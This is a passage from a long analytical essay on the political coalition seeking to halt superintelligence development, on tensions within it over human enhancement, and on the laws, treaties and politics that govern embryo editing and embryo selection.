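In March 2026 many of the same people endorsed a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that its supporters wrote it at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The supporters included trade unions, progressive campaigners, evangelical leaders and Steve Bannon. They agreed on 33 principles, including off-switches for powerful AI and criminal penalties for some executives.

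The declaration's clause on superintelligence repeats the earlier statement's two conditions for ending the prohibition, with a small change in wording. The statement called for a prohibition "not lifted before" both conditions held, whereas the declaration calls for one "until" they hold. Read strictly, "until" implies that the prohibition would then end, so someone who never wants superintelligence should find the declaration harder to sign. Johnnie Moore, who had called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary, endorsed it anyway, so he probably did not read it that strictly.

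Only the preamble mentions changes to human beings. It describes a race to replace people as workers, carers and companions, and criticizes an "influential fringe" that "even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". "Replacing" plainly covers people who would welcome AI successors, and "altering" is broad enough to cover embryo editing. But all 33 principles concern AI systems or the companies that develop and use them, so neither a clinic that ranks embryos by predicted IQ nor a mathematician who takes a memory drug violates any of them.

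Uploading, which MIRI gave as an example of enhancement in 2024, may be an exception. The declaration says that nobody should grant AI systems legal personhood or design systems that deserve it, and it rules out systems that can copy themselves or improve themselves autonomously. A working emulation of a human brain would deserve personhood if anything on a computer did. If an upload counts as an AI system, the declaration's supporters have come close to forbidding uploading, though the drafters were presumably thinking of chatbots.

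Some supporters have broader objections than the principles express. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, used the launch to accuse Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke at the launch about AI companies that had harmed children and threatened jobs. Both men wanted the same rules for AI, but Toscano would probably see a programme to produce researchers with an IQ of 205 as part of the transhumanist project, while Aguirre's complaint does not apply to it.

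### Four signatories

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* highlights the signatures of Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, and reports 904 other individual signatories and 313 organisations. Four of the others, named in an archived copy of the signature list, would have trouble agreeing on a statement about human enhancement: Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Ryan T. Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot and David Wood of London Futurists.

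Bourgon is the chief executive of MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to make some people cleverer than von Neumann. He signed a complaint about "altering" humanity, which seems inconsistent with that aim. He could argue that a few hundred enhanced researchers would leave the rest of the species unchanged, and that their purpose would be to stop AI from replacing everybody. Or he may have signed because he supported the clause on superintelligence, and tolerated the preamble.

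Anderson, who runs a conservative institute in Washington, and the philosopher Christopher Tollefsen assessed enhancement in terms of basic human goods such as life and knowledge in *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* (2008). By that standard, a drug that helps an adult learn is not obviously wrong, since knowledge is one of the goods, but destroying an embryo is. Baggot, a priest who teaches in Rome, edited the collection *Enhancement Fit for Humanity* (2022), whose title implies that some enhancements might be acceptable. Anderson and Baggot would therefore probably oppose Yudkowsky and Soares more firmly on the embryo techniques than on the treatment of adult volunteers, which they may not oppose at all.

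Wood, a transhumanist, defends what he calls the valuable core of the philosophy in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, while conceding that it has attracted a "shadow" of bad beliefs and attitudes. He also works part-time for a foundation that hopes to extend healthy life. He argues for this work because he suspects that people who feel hopeless about ageing are more willing to gamble on AI, since they expect to die anyway. If he is right, successful experiments on rejuvenating middle-aged mice would make people more patient about superintelligence. This transhumanist reason for supporting a halt doesn't depend on anyone becoming more intelligent.

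### Joe Allen and Humans First

Joe Allen, a critic of transhumanism, left Bannon's programme *War Room* after five years to help start a campaign group called Humans First, according to Spitfire News. He and MIRI both want to resist the AI companies, but for very different reasons.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Allen considers transhumanism all too common among the leaders of the AI boom. He thinks it should especially worry Christians because of its claim that human invention can supersede God's creation. He has never been convinced by the people he calls "doomers", who expect AI to bring collective ruin, but he found their warnings compelling enough to base a social movement on, even if they were exaggerated. Allen also told The Blaze that the "god-like" AI that companies promise is likely to be a "sales pitch", although he expects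 the real technology to be powerful.

Allen does not appear to have addressed MIRI's enhancement plan, so his view of it must be inferred from his definitions of transhumanism. In *Dark Aeon*, quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), he calls transhumanism "the great merger of humankind" with the machine. That description fits a brain implant but not embryo selection, which puts no machinery in the body. His other definition, a quest "to go beyond the human", seems to cover any method of producing someone two steps beyond von Neumann.

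Allen's conversation with Nicole Shanahan, host of the podcast on which he gave that second definition, suggests that he would also resist the embryo techniques. She described companies trying to grow human eggs in laboratories, a technology that would make large-scale embryo selection much easier, and said that stopping them was impossible. Allen replied that there would be "a massive fight" from people who believed they were meant to be more human than machine. He did not say which techniques he would ban.

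Humanity Plus' *Philosophy* (2023) advertised a debate in which Allen faced Max More and Natasha Vita-More, two founders of modern transhumanism, and the technologist Nell Watson. The organisers billed him as Bannon's "anti-transhumanist attack dog" and asked why critics focused on gods instead of the Renaissance and the Enlightenment, which they said had actually influenced transhumanism. They also insisted that technology was a tool that nobody had to worship. Pope Leo XIV likewise says that technology itself is not the problem, so this reply does not address the more careful form of the religious objection.

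Humans First owes more to the doomers than to Allen's theology. Transformer reports that Allen began discussing the group in the summer of 2025 with the heads of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies the technical and political risks of AI. The centre incubated the group and lent it money, and two of the centre's staff incorporated it in January 2026. It launched in March with a left-wing coalition and a right-wing one. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, leads the first. Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who helped organise the rally before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, leads the second.

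Spitfire News attended a town hall in a Manhattan church that month. More than fifty people came, and they talked about entry-level jobs, surveillance, schoolwork, and patients who consulted chatbots between therapy sessions. The organisers also warned that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The Spitfire News report mentions transhumanism only to explain what he used to discuss with Bannon.

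The alliance lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a conservative group under Kremer, who told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

Humans First's turn to conservatism did not satisfy its conservative critics. The publisher Jordan Schachtel claimed that a regulatory programme had been repackaged to sell it to the right. Others pointed to the Center for AI Safety's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to one of the movement's main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, gave the centre more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main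 funder. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not supported the centre for several years and that Humans First had taken no money from him. She also admitted that the group had not yet repaid its loan from the centre, but would not say how large the loan was.

One Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that Humans First had posted AI-generated pictures of protesters. Several of the critics also want few restrictions on AI companies, so they would have disliked the group regardless of who funded it.

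None of the complaints concerned enhancement, and MIRI is separate from the centre. Still, conservatives might react similarly if the plan became better known. Kremer said she had first heard of effective altruism only a couple of months earlier. A member who joined to protect her children from chatbots, and later learned that some of her allies hoped to breed more intelligent children, would have a much better reason to feel deceived than one who learned about a loan. For now the group has other priorities. In May more than sixty Trump loyalists signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined before release, and by the summer it was protesting against data centres.

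### Torres's charge against MIRI

The philosopher Émile Torres also wants to stop superintelligence, but accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing their reason for wanting to stop it. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 2025), Torres argues that the two men pose as defenders of humanity while hoping that posthumans, its technologically altered descendants, will replace it. The Center for Genetics and Society, a progressive group that opposes heritable genetic modification, republished the article on its website.

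Torres distinguishes two kinds of extinction. In "terminal extinction", our species dies out. In "final extinction", it dies out without leaving any posthuman descendants. If human beings gradually gave way to digital minds they had created, that would be terminal but not final extinction. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares fear only final extinction and would count the digital minds as "humanity". A reader who agrees with them that humanity must survive may therefore have agreed to a future in which our species dies out, which she would hate.

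Most of the evidence is Yudkowsky's own remarks. Torres quotes him telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind a better organism replacing him, only one that wasn't better. He told Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, that he would ultimately sacrifice everyone if this were the only way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, and if it would reliably work. He also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a "very crippled child". He imagined that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park.

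These remarks are less sinister in context, but not harmless. The sacrifice was hypothetical, and Torres fairly reports that Yudkowsky denied that humanity faces such a choice. An answer to a hypothetical shows what a person values most rather than what he plans to do. In the conversation about children, Yudkowsky said he saw the case for letting living people choose eternal youth without upgrading their brains, which suggests he did not expect them to be dead. The remark about the park opens with "Maybe there's enough real sentiment in people", so he may have been describing a wish to preserve the Earth by moving its inhabitants elsewhere.

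In this future, ordinary human children would disappear. Nobody would have to kill anyone, since parents would only have to keep choosing something else. A person who shares Kass's view of procreation, or Adrienne Asch's objection to judging a possible child by a single trait, has good reason to be alarmed by Yudkowsky's comparison, even if she doesn't believe he is secretly indifferent to whether she lives or dies.

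The charge of concealment is weaker. Torres quotes MIRI's communications strategy as proof that it eventually wants superintelligence, but MIRI had published that document on its website the year before the book came out. The book's supplement openly discusses enhanced researchers who would build an aligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky also gave Faggella an interview, which The Trajectory titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. Torres's charge is stronger against the printed book, whose title sets no time limit and which gives enhancement very little space. A person who read only the book could easily take its authors for permanent opponents of superintelligence. But Torres's claim that they want superintelligence as quickly as possible is hard to reconcile with their support for a halt that they expect to last for decades.

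Torres attributes the same views to Yudkowsky, Soares and the whole group of movements Torres calls TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism and effective altruism, but most of the evidence for those views comes from Yudkowsky. Wood complains in *Against Contractionism* that a hostile critic can always find someone in a movement who has said something frightening and then attribute it to everyone else. This is a reasonable defence of Soares, and of anyone at MIRI who simply doesn't want to die, but not of Yudkowsky, who said these things himself.

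Torres concludes that governments should ban superintelligence permanently. The argument in Truthdig runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: A superintelligence that people could not control would probably kill everyone.

Premise 2: People could not keep control of a system that continually rewrote itself.

Premise 3: Even if they could, they would use it to create the posthuman future, in which our species would die out.

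Conclusion: Nobody should ever build it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the first premise. Torres bases the second on an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison assumes that such an AI is impossible, which is what it needs to prove. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate well-tested laws, and nobody has established a similar law against an AI that keeps its goals while improving itself. An AI that wanted to protect people would have a reason to make sure its successors wanted the same. But Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that such an AI is possible in practice, so both positions are informed guesses.

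The third premise depends on who controls the superintelligence. A transhumanist might use it to replace humanity, but the Southern Baptist Convention and most electorates would not. If control were possible, Torres would have a strong reason to keep superintelligence away from transhumanists, but a weaker reason to keep it away from everyone forever.

Torres does not discuss the plan to enhance alignment researchers in the article. But if Torres is right that control is impossible, the plan is pointless. Enhanced researchers could at best confirm that nobody should build a superintelligence, which Torres thinks people of ordinary intelligence can already see.

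### The campaign groups

Torres names Stop AI, an American protest group, as an ally in demanding a permanent ban. PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt that could end once developers can show that their systems are safe. It is less clear whether ControlAI, which lobbies politicians in Britain and America, wants a permanent ban. Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* introduces its US director as someone who thinks the safest course might be to ban superintelligence outright "rather than pretend we already understand it". Leahy's reason is a lack of understanding, which research can reduce, so the ban may not need to be permanent. In 2024 ControlAI published a plan, *A Narrow Path*, that would have governments prevent superintelligence for twenty years.

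Human enhancement is not among the central demands of Stop AI, PauseAI or ControlAI. Stop AI's members want a permanent ban, so they can disagree about enhancement without disagreeing about AI. Supporters of PauseAI and ControlAI will eventually need an opinion about what could make superintelligence safe, and some may then find that they support or strongly oppose enhancing researchers. Leahy shares religious conservatives' worry about falling birth rates, which he blames on technology, but this does not show whether he would support gene therapy to enhance mathematicians.

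### Transhumanists who oppose a halt

Allen and Toscano treat transhumanism and the race to build superintelligence as a single project, and many transhumanists do support both. On 9 January 2026, Max More, Natasha Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg debated Yudkowsky at an online event held by the transhumanist organisation Humanity Plus, which had earlier advertised the debate with Allen. All four had been active on the Extropians mailing list, where much of modern transhumanism began in the 1990s. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author describes himself as firmly pro-AI, says the event showed growing tension between transhumanists and doomers.

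More mainly argued that a halt would also kill people, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and superintelligence might cure it. About 40 million people die each year from causes related to old age, which is 0.5 per cent of a world population of about 8 billion. If superintelligence would end these deaths at once, and only people alive today are counted, a rough calculation suggests that a one-year delay would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A fifty-year halt, about as long as the enhancement plan might need, would have to lower it by 25 percentage points.

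Yudkowsky can accept this arithmetic and still want a halt because he thinks extinction is almost certain without one. Someone who put the risk at 10 per cent could not do both unless they also counted future generations or doubted that superintelligence would cure ageing so quickly. Wood's mice are also relevant, because any progress against ageing that does not require superintelligence reduces the harm done by waiting for it.

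More had two further objections, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unofficial summary of the debate. He feared that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent everyone from building AI, and he saw no reason why many AIs with different training should all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied to the second point that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, would treat you much like an AI with one. On enforcement, he proposed a treaty under which America and China would bomb the data centres of a country that defied them.

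Sandberg took a position between the two. He favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards, hoping that one would catch a danger that slipped through another. Vita-More preferred merging with AI to fearing it, and wanted people to give some weight to the preferences AIs express.

Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky was sceptical when others suggested that people might merge with AI or use it to enhance their own thinking, while Stellar Moments reports that he had "some hope" for human intelligence augmentation. The two reports are compatible if he distrusts enhancement that relies on AI and is more hopeful about enhancement that starts from a human brain. He said that many humans start out friendly, and that it is possible to tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has succeeded. He does not think anyone can learn from a weak AI's pleasant remarks whether it will still be on our side when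 it is much more intelligent.

He was also receptive to Sandberg's suggestion of emulating whole human brains. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of themselves, observe what happened, and proceed carefully until they could solve alignment or become superintelligent. This goes far beyond the enhancement described in the supplement to his book, where the researchers remain biological and well short of superintelligence. People who dislike ranking embryos by IQ will find self-modifying uploads much more objectionable.

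At a transhumanist event that the organisers later put on YouTube, Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". This supports Torres's claim that Yudkowsky shares the ideals of the transhumanists who want to build superintelligence now, but the setting suggests he was not trying to hide it.

Some people who share these ideals oppose a halt for reasons other than optimism about AI. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, the computer scientist Mark Miller, whose long-term goals resemble Yudkowsky's, argues that a pause would increase the chance of a single AI dominating everyone, which he regards as the greatest danger. So transhumanists disagree about the halt even when they agree about what they want afterwards, and a campaign against transhumanism would attack some of the halt's most committed supporters as well as some of its opponents.

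### Stopping first and arguing later

Yudkowsky and Soares hope to keep the coalition together by putting off the argument about enhancement until frontier AI development has stopped. In the supplement published by If Anyone Builds It, they write that people who dislike their plan "can still shake hands" with them on stopping development first.

This has worked reasonably well so far. Soares has made his case to conservatives in The American Conservative's *Nate Soares Warns of Superintelligent AI*. Spitfire News reports that after a talk at Harvard, one of the book's two authors came across a Humans First meeting there and described it online as "hopeful stuff". If the archived list is accurate, the declaration is better evidence, because Bourgon and Anderson signed it about five months after Torres's article appeared, although signing did not require either of them to give anything up.

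The offer is most persuasive to people who believe that superintelligence is close and would kill them. Walter Kim, who worries about machines that nobody can control, loses little by accepting it. Allen has less reason to accept, because he doubts that AI will bring collective ruin and opposes it largely because he sees it as part of transhumanism. He would be postponing his objection to one transhumanist technology to stop another. Torres thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill everyone but doesn't expect one soon. The movement's best-known critics of transhumanism are therefore among the people least likely to feel that the dispute over transhumanism has to wait.

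The offer also treats the two sides unequally, because Yudkowsky and Soares would postpone the argument about enhancement but not the work itself. In the same supplement, they invite biologists, funders and policymakers who could help with that work to contact them. Opponents who keep quiet until the halt is secure may therefore find that enhanced babies have already been born. Newspapers and websites have begun to present the research as an answer to AI. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) describes Benson-Tilsen as racing against the singularity, under a headline about whether "super babies" can save us. He had spent seven years at MIRI before concluding that he was not clever enough to solve alignment.

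A fairer truce would suspend enhancement research too, but Yudkowsky and Soares could not easily agree to this. By their own account, the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment. If enhancement research began only once a treaty was in force, the halt would have to last even longer, which would make it more likely to fail.

An opponent of enhancement could instead demand a ban on it as a condition of supporting the halt. Whether she should depends on how bad she thinks enhancement is and how much her demand would reduce the halt's chance of success. Suppose she gives a halt without enhancement a value of 100, a halt followed by enhancement 60, and no halt 0. She thinks that if both sides defer the dispute, the halt has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and enhancement then has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead. The expected value of deferring is 0.5 × (0.5 ×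 100 + 0.5 × 60), or 40. If she insists on a ban that would be effective, the expected value is 100 multiplied by the halt's new chance of success. She should therefore defer only if insisting would reduce that chance below 40 per cent.

A person who gave enhancement a value of 10 would insist unless the chance of a halt fell below 27.5 per cent, so the deferral is least stable among the strongest opponents of enhancement. Some of them would reject the calculation. A Catholic who believes that discarding an embryo is killing may refuse to weigh it against anything. She could still accept the deferral in good conscience, because supporting a ban on superintelligence does not make her responsible for what a fertility clinic does.

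Yudkowsky and Soares would be in a weak bargaining position if an ally demanded that a halt to AI development also outlaw human enhancement. They believe that everyone will die unless AI development stops, so they should prefer a halt with that condition to no halt at all. An ally who is less afraid of AI has less to lose by leaving, and can therefore ask for more. If several religious groups realised this while governments were negotiating a treaty, whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized" might be settled before anyone stopped building AI. No major group in the coalition is known to have made such a demand, and doing so would make little sense before any government had agreed to negotiate.

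The proposal also sets no clear date for the postponed argument. A treaty would reduce the immediate danger, but the chips and the knowledge would still exist, and a government could always leave. After ten years, Yudkowsky and Soares might reasonably say that the halt was still too fragile for its supporters to quarrel. Meanwhile, parents in countries that permitted embryo selection would keep using it, and it would become more ordinary and harder to ban with each year its opponents stayed silent.

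## Whether opponents could block enhancement: laws, politics and opinion

An American clinic may not start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, but it may let parents choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Most opponents of enhancement dislike both practices. They have blocked editing but not selection, in large part because they tend to win when they only have to keep existing rules in place. Congress would have to pass legislation either to permit editing or to forbid selection.

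The second premise of the permanent-ban argument requires opponents to block enhancement in every country for as long as the halt lasts. The plan might need only a few hundred enhanced researchers, so a single country that allowed enhancement could defeat a ban that all the others enforced.

### The American budget rider

A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product on Americans must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may begin thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. Since the 2016 budget year, Congress has attached a rider to the law that funds the FDA. The current version, published on GovInfo as Section 734, forbids the agency to spend money acknowledging an application for research that involves deliberately creating or altering an embryo to carry a "heritable genetic modification". The agency must treat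 any such application as not received, so the thirty days never begin and no trial can lawfully start.

Companies may still use private money to edit embryos in a laboratory, provided nobody tries to start a pregnancy with them. But the rider also blocks some medicine unrelated to enhancement, such as mitochondrial replacement. In this procedure, doctors combine the parents' main DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Britain and Australia permit it to prevent serious disease, but American clinics cannot offer it.

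The rider expires with each budget and has to be renewed in the next spending bill, which has probably helped it to last. Agencies close if Congress doesn't fund them, so nobody will defeat a whole spending bill to remove two sentences about embryos. Anyone who wants to remove those sentences has to propose it openly, and can expect opponents to accuse them of wanting designer babies.

Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) describes how a House committee restored the rider in 2019 after Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the relevant subcommittee, left it out of his draft. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, proposed restoring it. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who carries a mutation that puts her at high risk of breast cancer, said that editing might one day remove it from her family. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, complained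 that the rider blocked every application regardless of merit and that Congress had originally added it without debate. The committee still restored it by voice vote. Bishop had come to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy wrote something better, which they still have not done.

There is also little organised pressure for repeal, because few couples need editing to have a healthy child. Undark (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year, all to couples who would pass the disorder to every embryo. Other carriers can legally test their embryos and choose an unaffected one, which makes the ban on editing easier to maintain.

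In 2026 the embryo rider was secure but not guaranteed to last. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House kept it in the 2027 funding bill it passed in June. The Senate did not pass a bill in time, and a stopgap law kept agencies running at the previous year's rate until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). Stopgaps normally carry over the old conditions as well as the old funding, so the rider should have remained in force. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, reports that Democrats would take control of Congress in January 2027. In December the White House was preparing for another stopgap, to the end of March, and Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) notes that this would let the new majority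 reconsider policy riders. Given what happened in 2019, Democratic control would not necessarily end the embryo rider.

Congress would have to renew the rider about fifty times to sustain a fifty-year halt. If the chance of renewal were 95 per cent each year, the chance of renewing it all fifty times would be about 8 per cent. At 99 per cent a year, it would be about 61 per cent. Eleven successful budgets are too few to show which annual figure is closer to the truth.

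### Treaties and foreign laws

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine that opened for signature in 1997, allows an intervention that seeks to modify the human genome only if its purpose is preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic and it does not aim to change the genome of any descendants. The rule about descendants forbids germline editing even for disease. The rule about purpose also covers living adults, so it would forbid a gene therapy that made a healthy mathematician more intelligent, even if her children inherited nothing.

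The article does not cover memory drugs, brain implants or embryo selection, since none of them modifies a genome. Article 14 bans using fertility treatment to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious sex-linked disease, but the treaty has no equivalent rule about intelligence.

About thirty countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany never signed it, but their own laws forbid clinics to implant edited embryos. In a worldwide survey published in *The CRISPR Journal* in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Many other countries had no clear rule.

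Opponents have had less success at the United Nations. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban cloning babies, a goal almost every government shared. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research, and negotiators could not agree. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", and to prohibit genetic engineering techniques that may be contrary to dignity. The declaration is not legally binding, and Britain, which voted against it, went on licensing research cloning.

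### The cloning moratorium of 2002

Kass had a better chance to change American law than most critics of biotechnology. President George W. Bush opposed all human cloning, the House of Representatives had voted in 2001 to ban it, and Bush had made Kass chairman of his bioethics council.

*Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, covers cloning to produce a child and cloning to produce an embryo for research, usually to obtain stem cells, which destroys the embryo. All seventeen members who took a position opposed cloning a child. On research cloning, seven wanted to permit it under regulation, seven wanted to ban it, and three wanted a moratorium. Since neither group of seven had a majority, those who wanted a ban joined the three who wanted a moratorium, and together they recommended a permanent ban on cloning children and a four-year moratorium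 on research cloning. Baptist Press reported that the eighteenth member abstained.

The ten members supported the moratorium for different reasons. Some thought it was always wrong to create embryos for research, and saw the moratorium as a partial victory that gave them time to persuade the public. Others wanted scientists to show in animals that cloned embryos offered something adult stem cells did not. They also wanted rules to protect egg donors and track every embryo, and argued that researchers who could carry on without such rules would have little incentive to help write them. The moratorium was to lapse after four years unless Congress acted.

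Kass and Fukuyama voted for the four-year moratorium on research with cloned embryos. Sandel and the theologian William May, two leading critics of designing children, voted against it, preferring to let the research proceed under regulation. Sandel later used May's phrase "openness to the unbidden" in arguing against designing children.

Congress adopted neither the ban nor the moratorium. Progress Educational Trust's *US panel recommends therapeutic cloning moratorium* reported that two rival bills had stalled in the Senate, one to ban all cloning and one to ban only the cloning of children. The White House urged senators to pass the complete ban, according to Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002). The House passed the ban again in 2003, but the Senate again did not. The United States still has no federal statute against human cloning, because neither side would support a law that accepted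 the other's view of research embryos.

In the cloning debate, opponents had the president, the House, a majority of the council and overwhelming public support for at least half of what they wanted, but they got nothing. Thirteen years later, Congress put an effective ban on edited babies into a spending bill without discussing it. The cloning debate should discourage anyone who hopes to attach a ban on enhancement to a treaty on superintelligence, because an extra demand that some necessary allies reject can keep the part everybody supports from passing.

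### Scientific caution

Religious and humanist objections only partly explain why gene-edited children are rare. Many scientists who don't object to enhancement also oppose editing embryos for now, because they think it is unsafe. After He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, Chinese authorities imprisoned him for three years.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They estimated that research to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade", Undark reports. They also feared that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution. Many of their members develop gene therapies for living patients, and a scandal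 over babies harmed by heritable editing could hurt that work.

Editing embryos poses serious technical problems. It can change some cells and miss others, which is called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it may find the correct change in those and transfer an embryo whose other cells have different DNA. Accuracy has improved, however. Undark describes an experiment on ordinary body cells in which prime editing, a newer technique, produced unintended insertions or deletions in fewer than one in 500 edits.

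That may be good enough to correct a single mutation, but it is much less reassuring for intelligence, which could require about 315 edits to reach Benson-Tilsen's target. If each edit independently carried a 1 in 500 chance of such an error, an embryo would have about a 47 per cent chance of at least one. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor quoted in *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (Paul Froelich: Uncensored, 2026), thinks editing for intelligence is at least a century away.

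Patents are another barrier. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that licenses prime editing, told Undark that its licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. A company might ignore the restriction in a country where the institute had no patent, but its investors would have to accept that it could not easily sell the product elsewhere.

Opponents who rely on patents or doubts about safety should expect to lose allies as the technology improves, because patents expire and experiments could eventually resolve the doubts. A geneticist who supports a ten-year moratorium may have no objection once it ends, but a Catholic who objects to making children in a laboratory will still object.

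### Companies that want to edit embryos

Several American companies set out in 2025 to make heritable editing possible. Their founders usually talked about disease, but some said openly that they also wanted enhancement. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio's technology was intended to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits. The company asked on its website why only the smart should have access to smart genes.

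Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, went further in a talk in Berkeley. He showed a slide saying that germline modification was "only for enhancement", since parents who want to avoid disease can nearly always select an embryo instead. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher who strongly criticizes these companies, similarly told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that the companies were not being honest and were ultimately in the business of improving babies. This testimony is very useful to opponents of enhancement because it suggests that a medical exception would benefit very few patients.

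Two of the companies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, soon closed. A news report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. Opponents did not close them, although it must be harder to raise money for a product that no one can legally sell.

Others remain, including Preventive, in San Francisco. It has raised $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, an article on the Slovenian site Bibaleze that relays reports from British and American newspapers. Altman is therefore helping to fund research on embryo editing while OpenAI tries to build the superintelligence that the halt movement wants to forbid. Preventive's co-founder, Lucas Harrington, says that the company is only doing preclinical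 research and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering trials.

Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, now runs a successor in New York, Origin Genomics. The company has said it will work only in the United States, on serious inherited diseases, and under independent ethical oversight. NPR visited its laboratory, where scientists test gene-editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. Tie hopes to collect enough evidence of safety to persuade Congress to drop the rider. She says she has no interest in enhancement. But if she succeeded, she would remove the safety objection that most scientists share, and later companies could use much of what hers had learned.

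Even then, permission to treat disease would not automatically extend to enhancement. A gene editor that corrected the mutation behind Tay-Sachs disease would not raise IQ, and the FDA would expect separate evidence for each new set of changes. The agency would have to decide whether the benefit to a healthy embryo justified the risk, and it might refuse for a long time on those grounds alone, without any appeal to human dignity.

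### Permissive countries

A company that cannot get permission at home can look for it abroad. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in a foreign country and thought a well-funded team could probably do it within 12 to 24 months. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder talked about running trials in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules for clinical research, though these would have edited adults' genes.

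None of these plans is known to have produced a child, and places that allow such work now may not always do so. In 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the law authorizing zones such as Próspera was unconstitutional. Still, an American couple who travelled for treatment would not violate the budget rider, which restricts only what the FDA may do. Alta Charo, an American expert on law and bioethics, told NPR that such "genome-editing tourism" was her main fear.

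Opponents might gain more from a botched attempt at embryo editing abroad than from any argument about human nature. The scandal over He Jiankui's edited twins led China to make implanting edited embryos a crime, and American politicians still remembered it when they restored the rider in 2019. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who thinks editing may eventually help some families, worries that a company in a hurry will make a mistake that sets back the whole field. But if a company's first edited children were healthy, governments that had refused to allow the procedure would face pressure from their own patients.

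### Embryo selection after Alabama

Companies that rank embryos by predicted IQ did not have to show the FDA that the rankings worked. The agency has traditionally done little to oversee tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down its attempt to regulate them more strictly. No federal law limits which traits parents may consider.

The obvious way for religious opponents to stop embryo selection would be to give embryos the legal status of children. Alabama's Supreme Court came close to doing this on 16 February 2024, when it ruled that parents could sue over the death of a frozen embryo as they could over the death of a child. Several clinics stopped offering IVF because they feared ruinous lawsuits. Although Alabama is one of the most religious and conservative states in America, its politicians passed a law protecting clinics from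 civil and criminal liability, which the governor signed nineteen days after the judgment. The law left the court's view of embryos unchanged.

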